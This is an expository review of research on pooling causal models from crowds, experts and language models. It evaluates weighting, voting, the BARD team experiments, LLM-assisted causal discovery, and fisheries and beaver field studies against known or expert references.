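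The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were unlike the others', and were almost unrelated to a model's own accuracy. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a high probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. A school could likewise learn to give a belief less credence because the Adas hold it, but it would need known results for many comparable edges, and each result might take a month-long trial.

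### A few vetted experts or a weighted crowd

Lin and colleagues would recruit broadly, though not from the unrestricted public, and deal with unreliable answers afterwards through weighting and quality control. They reject the alternative of choosing a few good people at the start, which the school might prefer because the right weights are so hard to find. A small elite may have gaps that a wider group would fill, and it is hard to say in advance who knows about which edge. If the school had selected from the five-person panel by classroom experience, it would have kept Iris, Jonas and Kemi and lost the edge from sleep, which the weighting recovered.

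Lin and colleagues simulated one good expert, three moderate ones and one poor one, who answered questions about the order of 37 factors in a network. Giving more weight to the more accurate experts recovered the true order more clearly than a plain average did. But the researchers had set the experts' accuracy themselves, and a real school would have to estimate it. In their survey of 20 people, discussed in the next section, contributors differed widely.

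The case for vetting is strongest where most people share a mistake, because weighting by agreement then favours the people who are mistaken. Vetting helps only if the correct answers to the test come from outside the crowd. Suppose that 20 of 100 teachers judge 90% of edges correctly, the other 80 judge 60% correctly, and the school knows the answers for ten edges. If the school keeps everyone who gets at least nine right, it can expect to keep about 15 of the strong teachers and 4 of the weak ones. It could instead keep everybody and weight them by test score, which would preserve the knowledge of people who are strong on only part of the graph.

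Either way, the test edges have to resemble the edges the school cares about. The easiest to check are those leading to the same-day quiz score. Ada has both exactly right, so a school that chose or weighted its teachers by that test would trust her most, even though she is wrong about retention.

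## Controlled experiments with known answers

When researchers already know which causal links are real, they can score a crowd's answers directly instead of judging them by how well people agree. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) did this for single links in *Efficient Crowd Exploration of Large Networks*. They paid 726 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 350 pairs of terms, such as intelligence and foresight. About 50 workers judged each pair, choosing whether the first term causes the second, the second causes the first, something else causes both, or the two are unrelated.

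### A bias towards seeing causes

Of the 350 pairs, 85 came from a database of established causes and effects, and 90 came from a word-association study in which people named the first related word that came to mind. Berenberg and Bagrow made the other 175 by shuffling the terms within each set, so most of those pairs should be unrelated. The majority called 80% of the established pairs causal, but also 40% of their shuffled versions. An answer in either direction counted as causal, so these scores don't measure whether the crowd could tell cause from effect.

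A 40% false-positive rate would do more damage in a causal graph, where most pairs of factors have no edge between them. Suppose 20 factors have 20 true edges among their 190 pairs. A crowd with these rates would accept 16 of the true edges and 68 of the 170 false ones, so only about one in five accepted edges would be true.

Independent mistakes would rarely produce so many false majorities. If every worker had a 40% chance of calling any unrelated pair causal, more than half of 50 workers would do so for only about 6% of the pairs. Many people must therefore have found the same shuffled pairs plausible. Berenberg and Bagrow suspect a bias towards seeing causes where there are none, and add that some shuffled pairs may really be related, because the established pairs cover a fairly narrow range of subjects. Careless answers would also have raised the figure, since two of the four options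 counted as causal. But carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the majority called the other 60% of these pairs unrelated, which would almost never happen with random clicking.

Workers were typically less confident about the shuffled pairs, so giving less weight to low-confidence answers might have removed some of the errors. It might also have removed some true links, because workers were less sure of the established pairs, many of which were technical, than of the word associations.

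We can't tell from the experiment whether the majority was more accurate than the typical worker, because Berenberg and Bagrow scored only the majority. Ranking the workers would have been difficult anyway, because the median worker answered only three questions.

### A large network made from short chains

In a second experiment, Berenberg and Bagrow had workers build a whole network. Workers proposed causes that might have interesting effects, and others ranked them. The top eight causes each started a chain. Workers then suggested effects for each one, five people voted on each suggestion, and the most popular became the next term in the chain. This continued until the chains averaged about five terms.

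One chain ran from fear to sweating, dampness, mould and illness. Each link is believable by itself, but sweat doesn't make a house damp enough to grow mould. The workers who voted on a link could not see the rest of the chain, so they had no reason to notice that "dampness" meant different things in different links.

Another 96 workers then revised the chains. They saw each chain in full and added, deleted or reordered terms. The final network combined all 1,567 chains and had 394 terms and 1,329 links. Workers spent about 59 seconds per link, compared with 68 seconds when they judged one pair at a time.

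Combining the chains this way differs from voting because a single worker can add a false link to the network. The number of chains that contain a link is still a measure of its support. For example, 57 chains had discovery causing knowledge and 64 had knowledge causing discovery. Both directions may well be right, and if so, keeping only the more popular one would discard a true link.

This network has no known correct version to compare it with, so Berenberg and Bagrow asked 114 new workers about 100 pairs of terms from it. Most of the new workers approved of the existing links, even those that appeared in few chains. They also approved of most pairs that were two steps apart with no direct link, but were much less likely to approve of more distant pairs. The researchers take this as some evidence of the network's quality, and suggest that earlier workers had not yet added some of the missing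 links.

But people from the same marketplace could easily share the bias that appeared in the first experiment, and would then approve of one another's false links. Questions of the form "Do you think that A causes B?" also didn't distinguish direct from indirect effects, so approval of the two-step pairs doesn't show that a direct edge is missing.

### People and the Asia network

The Asia network of lung disease has a known structure. Lin and colleagues gave 20 people descriptions of its eight factors, without showing them the graph, and asked about the links. Some participants gave strong ratings on almost every question, while others' ratings varied from question to question. Participants broadly agreed on some questions but very little on others.

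These results use the size of the ratings and ignore their sign, so they don't distinguish a confident correct answer from a confident reversed one. Lin and colleagues don't report how well the 20 people's combined model matches the true network, or how it compares with the typical participant. The study therefore shows that people differ, but not that combining their answers helps. The researchers have released a benchmark, BN-Bench, for making such comparisons with ratings from people and language models.

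Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, scored people against known networks, but combined each person's own answers rather than answers from different people. The 15 participants had undergraduate-level training in science or engineering. In one method, a person judged each pair of factors separately. In the other, the person drew a small graph without cycles for every group of three factors, so each pair came up several times, each time with a different third factor. A majority vote among that person's answers then decided the edge between the pair.

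The researchers reported average results from three people per network. They removed the "tuberculosis or cancer" factor from the Asia network because it is a logical combination of two diseases, not a real thing in itself. The table gives the structural Hamming distance from the true graph.

| Network | Wrong edges, judging pairs | Wrong edges, judging threes and voting |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 4.67 | 1.67 |
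| Survey | 6.33 | 3.67 |
| Cancer | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Asia, modified | 11.67 | 11.33 |

The second method also eliminated the cycles that some people had produced in the Survey and Asia networks. But we can't credit all of the improvement to voting. The third factor gave people useful context, since it's easier to see that smoking causes breathlessness through lung damage when lung damage is part of the question. Vashishtha and colleagues also used the true graph to break ties, in order to estimate the best that people could do.

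On the modified Asia network, both methods produced more errors than an empty graph would have. The true graph has at most eight edges, so an empty graph would have at most eight errors, while people's graphs had more than eleven. The same people mostly knew the causal order of the variables, but not which effects were direct. After judging variables three at a time, they placed an average of only 1.33 of the true edges in the wrong order on that network, and none on the other three networks.

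Vashishtha and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts for the order and using data to find the edges. They gave the orders that people had produced to CaMML, a program that learns causal graphs from data. With 250 records from the Survey network, these orders reduced the number of true edges in the wrong order from 3.3 to 0. On the modified Asia network, they increased the number from 1 to 2, so a mostly correct order can still make a program's result worse.

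A vote across different people can also reintroduce cycles, as it did for the famine experts. In *iTAG* (2026), annotators draw the causal graph of a text generated from a known graph, and the procedure includes a step for removing cycles.

### Teams with modelling software

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded a larger effort to improve group reasoning with causal models. One of the resulting systems, BARD, lets a small team build Bayesian networks and write a report from them. Each member works alone on a step, such as choosing the factors or drawing the arrows, then publishes the result and sees the others' versions. Members can then discuss and revise their work. This is a form of the Delphi method, in which anonymous participants exchange answers and reconsider them.

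*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 BARD teams or to work alone. The 58 who worked alone used Google's ordinary office software. Over five weeks, participants worked on three problems about uncertain evidence, two of which had two parts. Markers gave points for correct answers and for specific observations in the explanations.

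| Problem | Individuals' average score | Teams' average score | Glass' delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 27% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 23% | 47% | 2.2 (both parts) |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 18% | 62% | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 10% | 23% | 1.4 (both parts) |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 19% | 34% | |

Glass' delta is the difference between the team and individual averages, divided by the standard deviation of the individuals, who are the control group. A value of 1.4 means that the average team scored 1.4 standard deviations above the average individual. The effects are very large, although the teams still missed most of the points in the Cyberattack problem.

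Besides having more members, the teams had software that calculated the probabilities, training in how to use it, and a report template with reminders of what to include. The individuals received a course on good reasoning and some instruction in calculating by hand. So we can't separate the value of combining people's models from the value of the tools.

Each BARD team had a facilitator who could merge the members' reports or choose the best one, so BARD didn't average anything either. The facilitator was the member with the highest score on an earlier quiz among those willing and trained to do the job. For 23 of the 114 reports, the facilitator submitted nothing, so the software submitted the member report with the highest rating, or the longest one if there were too few ratings. The final report could thus be one person's work, improved by discussion and chosen by the team.

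Even without special software, a team can score much higher than a typical individual by choosing its best member's report. The teams had about five active members. If five people work separately, their scores follow a bell curve, and someone can always identify the best report, that report will score on average about 1.2 standard deviations above a typical individual's. Real teams can't choose that reliably, but the calculation shows why comparing a team with one person strongly favours the team. Korb and colleagues did not test teams with ordinary software. They think it highly unlikely that such teams would have beaten BARD teams on these problems. That is plausible, but we still don't know how much of the BARD teams' gain they would have achieved.

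The problems also differ from the school's in that the text supplied all the probabilities, and participants had to combine them correctly. Kernel Error tests whether people understand that evidence for one explanation can make another less likely. If rain or a sprinkler could have made the lawn wet, learning that it rained should make us suspect the sprinkler less. Cyberattack tests whether people treat two pieces of evidence as independent when they may share the same errors. A Bayesian network does this arithmetic automatically, but it wouldn't help Ada, whose reasoning follows correctly from her false belief about quiz scores.

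### Separating the tools from the group

Two smaller experiments tested parts of BARD. In one, reported in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020), 59 people worked alone on three problems, including versions of Kernel Error and Cyberattack. Those who used BARD without its group features earned 48% of the points, and those who used Microsoft Word earned 32% (Glass' delta = 0.85). On the questions the problems explicitly asked, leaving out points for explanations, the scores were 48% and 20% (delta = 1.62).

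People working alone can therefore get much of BARD's benefit. Part of that benefit may come from training, because the software group had 3.5 hours to study its materials, while the other group had 1.5 hours for a shorter set. We can't subtract the 0.85 from the teams' deltas to find the effect of working together, because the two experiments differed in participants, training and working conditions.

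Crawford, Bolger and colleagues (2020) tested the exchange of causal graphs in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*. People with a little training drew graphs for two reasoning problems. They then saw six other graphs for each problem, rated them, and could revise their own. Both the revised graphs and the top-rated graphs were significantly closer to the correct answer than the initial ones. The top-rated graphs were also better than the revised ones, and rating seemed quicker and easier than revising.

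Korb and colleagues report gains of 0.5 to 1.3 on Glass' delta. The six graphs appeared to come from teammates, but the researchers had collected them earlier from similar participants and curated them, so the gains depend partly on that selection. A team that exchanged its own graphs might have had better or worse ones to choose from.

This is better evidence that people can learn from one another's causal graphs than the main BARD experiment gave, because the participants were already using the software when they drew their first versions. Choosing the top-rated graph also avoids the problem of cycles, since somebody drew that graph as a whole. But ratings help only if people can recognise a good graph. In these puzzles, they could check a graph against the information in the text. At the school, the 70 teachers who think like Ada would probably give her graph the highest rating.

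### Asking language models instead

Language models are cheaper to question than people, so researchers can use them to test larger networks. Vashishtha and colleagues tried their two methods on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. One test network, Child, has 20 factors, which form 1,140 groups of three, and each pair appears in 18 of them. Judging the factors in pairs produced 177 wrong edges and more than 3,000 cycles, while judging them in threes and voting on each pair produced 28 wrong edges and no cycles.

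Better questions account for some of that difference. When the researchers gave the model examples and had it reason step by step about each pair, the wrong edges on Child fell from 177 to 138 without any voting. On two medical networks, about Covid-19 and Alzheimer's disease, these improved pair questions led to slightly fewer wrong edges than the questions about threes (27 against 30, and 26 against 28). The voting method also used a stronger model, GPT-4, to settle ties, and a separate procedure to remove cycles. Repeated questions seem most useful on some of the larger networks, but the experiment doesn't show how much the voting itself contributes.

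In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) came closer to a real crowd by using three inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Each model answered two versions of the question three times, giving 18 responses for each of 26 known networks with between 8 and 70 factors. The researchers averaged the probabilities for each edge and kept the edge if its average was at least 0.3 and it didn't complete a cycle.

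This is a lenient cut-off. If only one of the three models includes an edge, but does so in all six of its responses with 95% confidence, the average is 6 × 0.95 / 18 = 0.32, which is enough. Even so, the ensemble found only 60% of the true edges on average, though it gave the right direction to 96% of those it found. For each missing edge, most responses must have omitted it or given it little support, so the models largely missed the same edges.

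Of the models' false edges, 31% were indirect effects reported as direct, and only 7% were true edges pointing the wrong way. Like the people who drew graphs of the Asia network, the models were better at identifying the order of events than the steps between them.

Language models can also have memorized published networks, which would inflate their measured accuracy. Kitson and Constantinou tried to prevent this by renaming the factors, so that "asia" became "endemic travel". But another language model with access to the true network wrote the new names and descriptions, and they acknowledge that the descriptions may have contained some causal hints.

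### When a vote rejects correct answers

The best way to combine answers also depends on whether a question has only one right answer. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) describes a test in which a small language model reads a story, draws its causal graph, and names the factors to hold constant when measuring one factor's effect on another. Several sets may be equally valid. If five of eight samples give valid answers but split two, two and one, while the other three give the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins the vote.

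On 12 difficult stories, voting among eight samples chose a valid set 31% of the time. A program that checked whether each set was valid for the graph its sample had drawn raised this to 81%. The graphs were mostly accurate, but only 10% were completely correct. With so few stories, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but voting can fail whenever votes are split among several good answers. For example, teachers who propose different but equally good timetables could be outvoted by a smaller group that agrees on a bad one.

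The check relies on the graph that the model drew, so it doesn't test against the truth. The gain from the check was 67 percentage points on the stories where the model's graphs were more accurate and 33 on the rest. A program using Ada's graph could likewise confirm that her plan follows from the graph without discovering that the graph is wrong.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

The clearest measurements of shared errors among language models come from subjects other than causal graphs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, did so on 99.87% of these questions.

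More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. A school that replaced weak models with strong ones might therefore get better individual answers but gain less from combining them. The correlation formula given earlier implies that adding more models with the same errors would help very little.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of shared errors weakening a vote. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that option often won the vote. These figures don't measure how correlated the models' errors about causal edges are.

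### Adding evidence with different errors

Combining language models with data gave clearer gains. Kitson and Constantinou also ran three causal-discovery programs on simulated records from the same 26 networks and merged the results with those of the language models, weighting the two sources equally.

| Source | Share of true edges found | Share of those with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
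| Language models | 60% | 96% |
| Programs using data | 80% | 77% |

The programs found 445 true edges that the language models missed, and the merged result kept 379 of them. The language models helped with the direction of edges, which is often impossible to determine from observational data alone. Merging corrected 210 of the 312 true edges where the programs favoured the wrong direction or were unclear.

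Kitson and Constantinou scored the finished graphs with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances the share of true edges found against the share of reported edges that are true. The merged graph scored higher than the better of the two sources on 22 of the 26 networks, and its average advantage across all 26 was 0.056. Its average advantage over the language models alone was 0.188. The researchers also report that variety among the responses and programs contributed considerably to the result.

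The source that deserves more weight depends on the network. *CauTion* reports that a language model alone was competitive on small graphs but much worse on large ones. On the Alarm and Win95pts networks, relying on a language model was less accurate than a majority vote among causal-discovery programs. The vote also beat the individual programs, so pooling helped there.

Kitson and Constantinou's main test gave their programs 10,000 clean records simulated from each true network, which is unusually good evidence. A school would have far fewer pupils, some missing test results, and causes of retention that nobody had measured. Its data could still correct mistakes its teachers share, but probably not as reliably.

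## Field studies of pooled causal models

Participants in the BARD experiments could check their graphs against a text that supplied the facts. Anglers trying to increase the pike in their lake have no such text, and the scientists who advise them may also be wrong. Field researchers have therefore scored pooled causal models against expert opinion or later outcomes.

### Pike in German angling clubs

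German angling clubs own or lease the fishing rights to their waters, so they decide whether to release young pike, restrict catches or improve the habitat. Aminpour Mohammadabadi (2020), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems*, tested whether club members' pooled causal models would resemble those of scientists. The study used causal models from 135 ordinary anglers, 52 club managers and 31 fisheries managers, who look after the waters. It also appeared as a journal article, *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems* (2020).

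Before learning anything about pike, participants at workshops in Lower Saxony received factors such as prey fish, cormorants, spawning grounds and angling pressure, and each drew a fuzzy cognitive map of how these affect one another. They could add factors on blank cards, and the final list had 19. Seventeen fisheries scientists also drew maps, which the researchers averaged to make the reference model.

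To build the crowd's model, the researchers averaged the maps within each of the three groups, then took the median of the three averages for each edge, as the school did with its professions. For comparison, they made a plain average for each group and random maps with realistic edge weights. They measured similarity to the reference model in four ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
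| Centrality | How well connected six factors are that matter for managing pike | The crowd came closest. Anglers put more emphasis on angling pressure, and both kinds of manager on habitat |
| Strong edges | Which edges have a weight of at least 0.33, positive or negative | The crowd matched about 70%, the single groups 53% to 63%, and the random maps about 30% |
| Eigenvalues | The overall shape of the network, summarised in a few numbers | The crowd came closest, and was closer than most individuals |
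| Simulation | How all the factors respond to 10,000 random changes | The crowd's average distance was the smallest |

The score for strong edges is the number of edges that are strong in both models divided by the number that are strong in at least one. This slightly exaggerates the differences. If two models have equally many strong edges, a score of 70% means that each contains 82% of the other's. On the same assumption, the single groups' models contained 69% to 77% of the scientists' strong edges, the random maps contained 46%, and the crowd's lead over the best single group was about 5 points.

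The random maps are useful because people who know nothing can still gain from averaging, as the 100 guessers did earlier, so a high score alone would not show that club members know anything about pike. The gap between 30% and 70% shows that they know a good deal that scientists also believe.

### Closer than most individuals, in shape

The comparison with individuals, which is most relevant to the typical contributor, used the eigenvalue measure. Eigenvalues describe a network's structure without regard to which factor is which. If we swapped the labels "repetition" and "spacing" in Ben's map of learning, its eigenvalues would stay the same, but the map would then show repetition producing lasting learning and spacing producing good quiz scores, which is the opposite of what he believes.

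A close match on this measure therefore doesn't show that the crowd had the right causes in the right places. Averaging could also produce some of the match. One person's map has fewer edges, many of them strong, while an average of many maps has many weak ones. The reference model is an average of 17 maps, so another average may resemble it in shape more than any single map could. Scoring each angler on strong edges or simulated responses would have better tested whether the crowd beat the typical angler.

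### When more people made the average worse

The researchers also drew 100 random samples of each of several sizes from the 218 people and pooled the maps in each sample. As the samples became larger, the error under plain averaging fell at first and then grew, but it kept falling when the researchers averaged by group and took the median.

Aminpour Mohammadabadi attributes the growing error to social influence. Anglers talk to each other and learn from the same materials, so they share biases, which accumulate in larger samples. Widely held beliefs about things that are easy to observe, such as prey fish, reeds and hiding places, outweigh specialised knowledge that only a few people have. Averaging within each group first keeps the largest group from dominating, and taking the median across groups discards an extreme opinion that only one group holds.

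The idea that a larger sample accumulates bias is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of averages. Under the earlier formula for correlated errors, extra people may add little, but they don't make an average worse. Suppose that the average weight all 218 people give an edge differs from the scientists' weight by b, and that individual weights have variance V. The average of n people drawn at random then has an expected squared error of about

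b² + V/n.

The shared bias, b, does not depend on sample size, and the second term shrinks as n grows. So the averaged edge weights must have moved closer, in expectation, to the scientists' weights as the samples grew.

The error that rose was a different quantity, the mean of the eigenvalue and simulation scores, neither of which is a simple average of edge weights. A plain average keeps every edge that anybody drew unless positive and negative weights cancel. Larger samples therefore produce maps with more weak edges and more feedback loops, including loops that no contributor drew, like the one among the famine experts. These loops may distort the simulations even while the individual weights improve. The median would remove many of these loops, because it sets an edge to zero unless at least two of the three groups support it.

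Group averages also become steadier as samples grow. A random sample of 200 people contains about 28 fisheries managers, but a sample of 20 contains only about three, so one unusual map can change the managers' average considerably.

### Which part of the method helped?

The researchers compared five rules for combining all 218 maps. An error of 0 would mean a perfect match with the reference model, but other values are useful mainly for ranking the rules.

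| Rule | Eigenvalue error | Simulation error | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of everyone | 0.337 | 0.940 | 0.64 |
| Group averages, then their mean | 0.164 | 0.721 | 0.44 |
| Group averages, with more weight for smaller groups | 0.124 | 0.687 | 0.41 |
| Group averages, then their geometric mean | 0.093 | 0.667 | 0.38 |
| Group averages, then their median | 0.084 | 0.623 | 0.35 |

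Giving the three groups equal weight accounted for 0.20 of the 0.29 improvement. Using the median or its alternatives made smaller differences. Plain averaging gives ordinary anglers 62% of the weight and fisheries managers 14%, while equal weighting gives each group a third.

About 85% of the fisheries managers had taken a course in fisheries management, compared with 18% of the club managers and 7% of the anglers. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving trained people more influence rather than from cancelling different groups' biases. But training can't explain all of the crowd's success, because the fisheries managers' own model matched at most 63% of the strong edges.

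The researchers had no second set of maps on which to test the winning rule. They had theoretical reasons for proposing the median, but they compared it with the alternatives on the same people and against the same reference model. Its narrow lead over the geometric mean could easily be luck. The advantage of grouping over plain averaging is more convincing because all four grouped rules had it.

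The study was also designed after its data were collected. Arlinghaus, Gray and colleagues explain in *A long road to shared understanding* that a team collected the maps in 2010 as the baseline for a different study of how anglers learn from scientists. Plans changed, and the maps went unused until two of the researchers analysed them for a paper published in 2015. The team saw only later that the maps could also test the wisdom of crowds, so it already had them when it settled details such as the cut-off for a strong edge and the six factors to compare. Repeating the study in other clubs, with every choice fixed beforehand, would show how much the results depend on those details.

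### A reference model made of opinions

All the pike scores measure distance from the average opinion of 17 scientists. Aminpour Mohammadabadi acknowledges that this reference may not be the best possible account of the fishery, or even the best scientific one, but argues that any limitation of the reference "equally applies to the other models in this study", so the comparison between the crowd and the single groups should still hold.

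This works if the scientists' mistakes are unrelated to everyone else's, because they then add roughly the same amount to every model's error and leave the ranking unchanged. But fisheries managers who learned from the scientists' textbooks may make the same mistakes. They would then score too well, as Ada would with a panel of like-minded teachers, and any rule that gave them more weight would look better than it is.

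We can't tell from the pike study whether this happened, but its participants had plenty of opportunity to absorb scientific opinion. German anglers generally have to take a 30-hour course to get a licence, and fisheries managers receive further training, with help from state fisheries agencies. The researchers point out that the workshops also probably attracted the keener anglers. They are unsure whether the result would carry over to fisheries where the users have less training and responsibility.

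The common list of factors also made the task easier. Before the participants drew any arrows, the researchers had already chosen which factors mattered, using focus groups with anglers, trials with anglers and experts, and a review of the scientific literature on pike. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a crowd could have found these factors unaided, and the researchers leave open what would happen where people disagree about what belongs in the model.

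Michigan State University's press release about the study, *Fishing communities can model ecosystems as accurately as scientific experts*, claims more than the study supports. The study did not measure the scientists' accuracy, so it could not show that fishing communities were equally accurate. It also did not test whether the crowd could estimate how many pike a lake holds or how many of them anglers can safely take, which a club needs to know before it sets a catch limit.

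Fishers and scientists disagreed more sharply in Maine. *How do human actions affect fisheries?* (2022) used a survey to produce causal models of the lobster fishery from both groups, and the models differed on the relative impact of pollution, among other things. If we scored these fishers like the pike anglers, every difference would count as their mistake. But the models might equally differ because the scientists are mistaken, or because the waters each group knows best are different.

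### Striped bass and mixed groups

A second study, on striped bass in Massachusetts, used experts as judges instead of asking them for a reference model. *The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge About Complex Problems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2021) compared a mixed group with three uniform ones. Thirteen recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 fisheries managers each drew a map online. They had to include five factors, such as water temperature and the amount of prey, but could choose the rest. The researchers averaged the maps within each group and took the median of the three averages, as in the pike study.

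Eight fisheries scientists then rated the four models without knowing which group had produced each one. They judged five parts of the structure, such as the links between the bass and its prey, and six simulated scenarios, such as warmer water or more poaching. Aminpour Mohammadabadi gives the average ratings, converted from a seven-point scale to percentages.

| Model | Structure | Simulated responses |
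|---|---|---|
| Mixed group | 65% | Highest of the four |
| Fisheries managers | 55% | 50% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| Commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |

If 0% stands for the lowest mark and 100% for the highest, a rating of 65% corresponds to 4.9 out of 7, where 4 is the middle. It doesn't mean that 65% of the edges were right. The scientists rated the mixed group's model as fairly accurate and the structure of the two fishers' models as slightly inaccurate.

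The scientists judging the models didn't know which group had produced each one, so they couldn't favour a group on purpose, but they could still favour ideas they shared with it. The researchers recruited some of the managers and some of the judges from the same two agencies, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Massachusetts Division of Marine Fisheries. This overlap could have helped the managers finish second. It is less likely to explain why the mixed group beat them, since three quarters of that group were fishers.

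The mixed group was more diverse than the others, but it was also larger, with 32 members compared with 13 in the largest uniform group, and only its model was made by taking a median. That step alone could account for part of the result. The scientists also judged the factors that appeared in some models but not all, and counted how often each model left out a necessary factor or included a superfluous one. The mixed model made the fewest such errors, while the uniform groups' error rates ranged from 32% to 55%. The median tends to produce this pattern because it deletes any edge that only one group supports. This removes one group's misconceptions, but it would also remove a true link that only commercial fishers had noticed.

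Aminpour and colleagues also generated virtual groups by randomly reproducing the patterns in the real maps, and scored them against an ecosystem-based model used to manage fisheries. More diverse groups again did better. This supports the ratings with a benchmark that doesn't depend on the panel, though scientists built that model too, and the virtual fishers' beliefs can only resemble those of the 32 real fishers.

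The study's other evidence is weaker. The researchers counted four patterns in each map, including feedback loops and indirect effects, and treated a higher count than in random networks as a sign that a group understood complex causes. But a map can have many loops in the wrong places. The mixed group's map scored well on all four patterns, and so did the map of the recreational fishers, whom the scientists rated well below the managers. The managers' map had relatively few indirect effects.

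Evidence from other fields is less encouraging about diversity. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions* (2021), experts in collective intelligence have struggled to show that more diverse groups reliably produce better solutions, even when they set aside the obstacles such groups face in real life. The two fisheries studies suggest, more narrowly, that mixing groups helps when each has its own bias and the method of combining them keeps the largest group from determining the result.

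### Bonefish and a crowd that marks itself

In a more recent fisheries study, *Stakeholder diversity matters*, Jones, Santos and colleagues (2025) report that small, diverse groups can do as well as large ones. They pooled judgements about the state of a fishery and how it had changed, rather than causal models, so the study is more relevant to choosing people than to merging their maps. They used a survey of 210 people who fish for bonefish in South Florida (172 recreational anglers and 38 professional guides). Respondents had rated the quality of the fishing at seven dates from 1975 to 2015 on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

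The researchers measured each subgroup's error as its average percentage distance from the full crowd's mean. The error was 17.5% for the youngest respondents, 2.9% for those aged 45 to 54, 3.3% for random samples of 66 people, and 6.6% for random samples of 20. The researchers describe errors below 5% as very good and conclude that a sufficiently diverse small crowd is as effective as a large one.

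But a random sample resembles the crowd it comes from whether or not the crowd is right. Sampling theory predicts that the typical distance between the mean of n people and the mean of all N is proportional to

√(1/n − 1/N).

With N = 210, this is 0.213 for samples of 20 and 0.102 for samples of 66, so the smaller samples should have errors about 2.1 times as large. The reported errors differ by a factor of 2.0. We would expect a similar ratio from any 210 ratings, even if all of them were wrong.

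The measure can also assign larger errors to people who know more. Respondents aged 35 to 44 spent more days fishing than any other age group and included a higher proportion of guides. They rated recent fishing higher than the crowd did, which counted as error, although the researchers suggest they may have been better placed to judge. The recreational anglers' error was only 1.9%, but they made up 82% of the crowd they were measured against.

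The researchers note that the trend in the crowd's mean matches other data for the region, which gives it some outside support. They also cite an earlier study of a fishery with about 170,000 licence holders, in which the combined estimates of 33 anglers agreed with independent data on the fishery's size-dependent demographics. Agreement with independent data is a much better reason to trust a small crowd than its resemblance to a larger crowd.

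### Beavers, three years later

The most direct comparison between individual and pooled causal models comes from a study of beavers on the River Otter in Southwest England. Beavers returned to the river before 2010 after centuries of absence, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Beaver reintroduction, mental models and emotion*. In *Aggregated mental models predict observed outcomes following Eurasian Beaver (Castor fiber) reintroduction*, Blewett, Jacobs and Kok (2023) collected causal maps from local people and ran each one to get its predictions. Three years later, they asked the participants, who hadn't seen the predictions, what had happened to the factors in their maps.

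Individual maps predicted the outcomes weakly and very inconsistently. The pooled maps predicted them well throughout, and even better when the researchers set a stricter threshold for including an item, which kept the parts that more people shared. The researchers attribute the result to the same statistical effect that makes crowds good at simple estimates.

This goes beyond the pike study by testing the individual maps on their predictions and comparing those predictions with later events instead of expert opinion. But the researchers relied on the participants to report those events. People who had expected beavers to reduce flooding may have been quicker to notice a winter without floods. If most of them expected the same thing, their pooled predictions would agree with their reports even if the beavers had made no difference. River gauges and wildlife counts would not have this problem.

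Averaging can also strengthen the agreement between predictions and reports by making the reports more reliable. Suppose each person's predictions and reports both reflect what really happened, but with independent noise that has four times the variance of the real differences. One person's predictions then correlate at 0.20 with the same person's reports. If we average ten people's predictions and compare them with one person's reports, the correlation rises to 0.38. If we average the ten people's reports as well, it rises to 0.71. This last improvement comes entirely from a better record of events, because the predictions are the same. In a study with measured outcomes, any gain from pooling would come from the predictions alone.

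The result for stricter thresholds need not contradict the explanation offered for the pike study, that widely shared beliefs crowded out specialised ones, because the two methods are similar. Taking the median of three group averages also tests for agreement, since it removes what only one group believes. Unlike with a threshold on the number of people, though, a single large group can't keep a belief in the combined model by itself. If 135 anglers shared a belief that no manager held, the belief would survive a simple majority vote but not the median.

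Neither test helps much if people agree on very little. Santo (2017) studied landowners' models of the effects of North American beavers in Tierra del Fuego, where the authorities were considering eradicating them, and found no highly shared causal model. A strict threshold would leave few edges here, and a lenient one would produce a map that hardly anyone would recognise. Santo treated the lack of consensus as a finding in itself, and as a reason for some optimism about winning support for eradication.

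### Fishers and a changing climate

The largest of these studies examined what fishers would do, and what would happen to the fish, if the climate changed. Aminpour Mohammadabadi collected maps online from 1,464 recreational fishers in Massachusetts, North Carolina and Florida. Everyone used the same fixed set of factors, including water temperature, storminess, the abundance of their main target fish, and the number of days they intended to fish. The researchers averaged the maps within each state and simulated warmer water and more storms.

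| Change | Massachusetts | North Carolina | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer water: abundance of target fish | Falls | Falls | Generally rises |
| More storms: abundance of target fish | No change | Falls sharply | Falls more gradually |
| More storms: intended fishing days | Fall | Fall most steeply | Fall more gradually |

The researchers checked the fishers' concerns against about twenty years of records. Fishers in Massachusetts, where the sea had warmed the most, worried most about warming. Those in North Carolina, where stormy days had increased the most, worried most about severe storms. Concern about declining fish was also greatest in Massachusetts, which belongs to the region with the highest proportion of overfished stocks.

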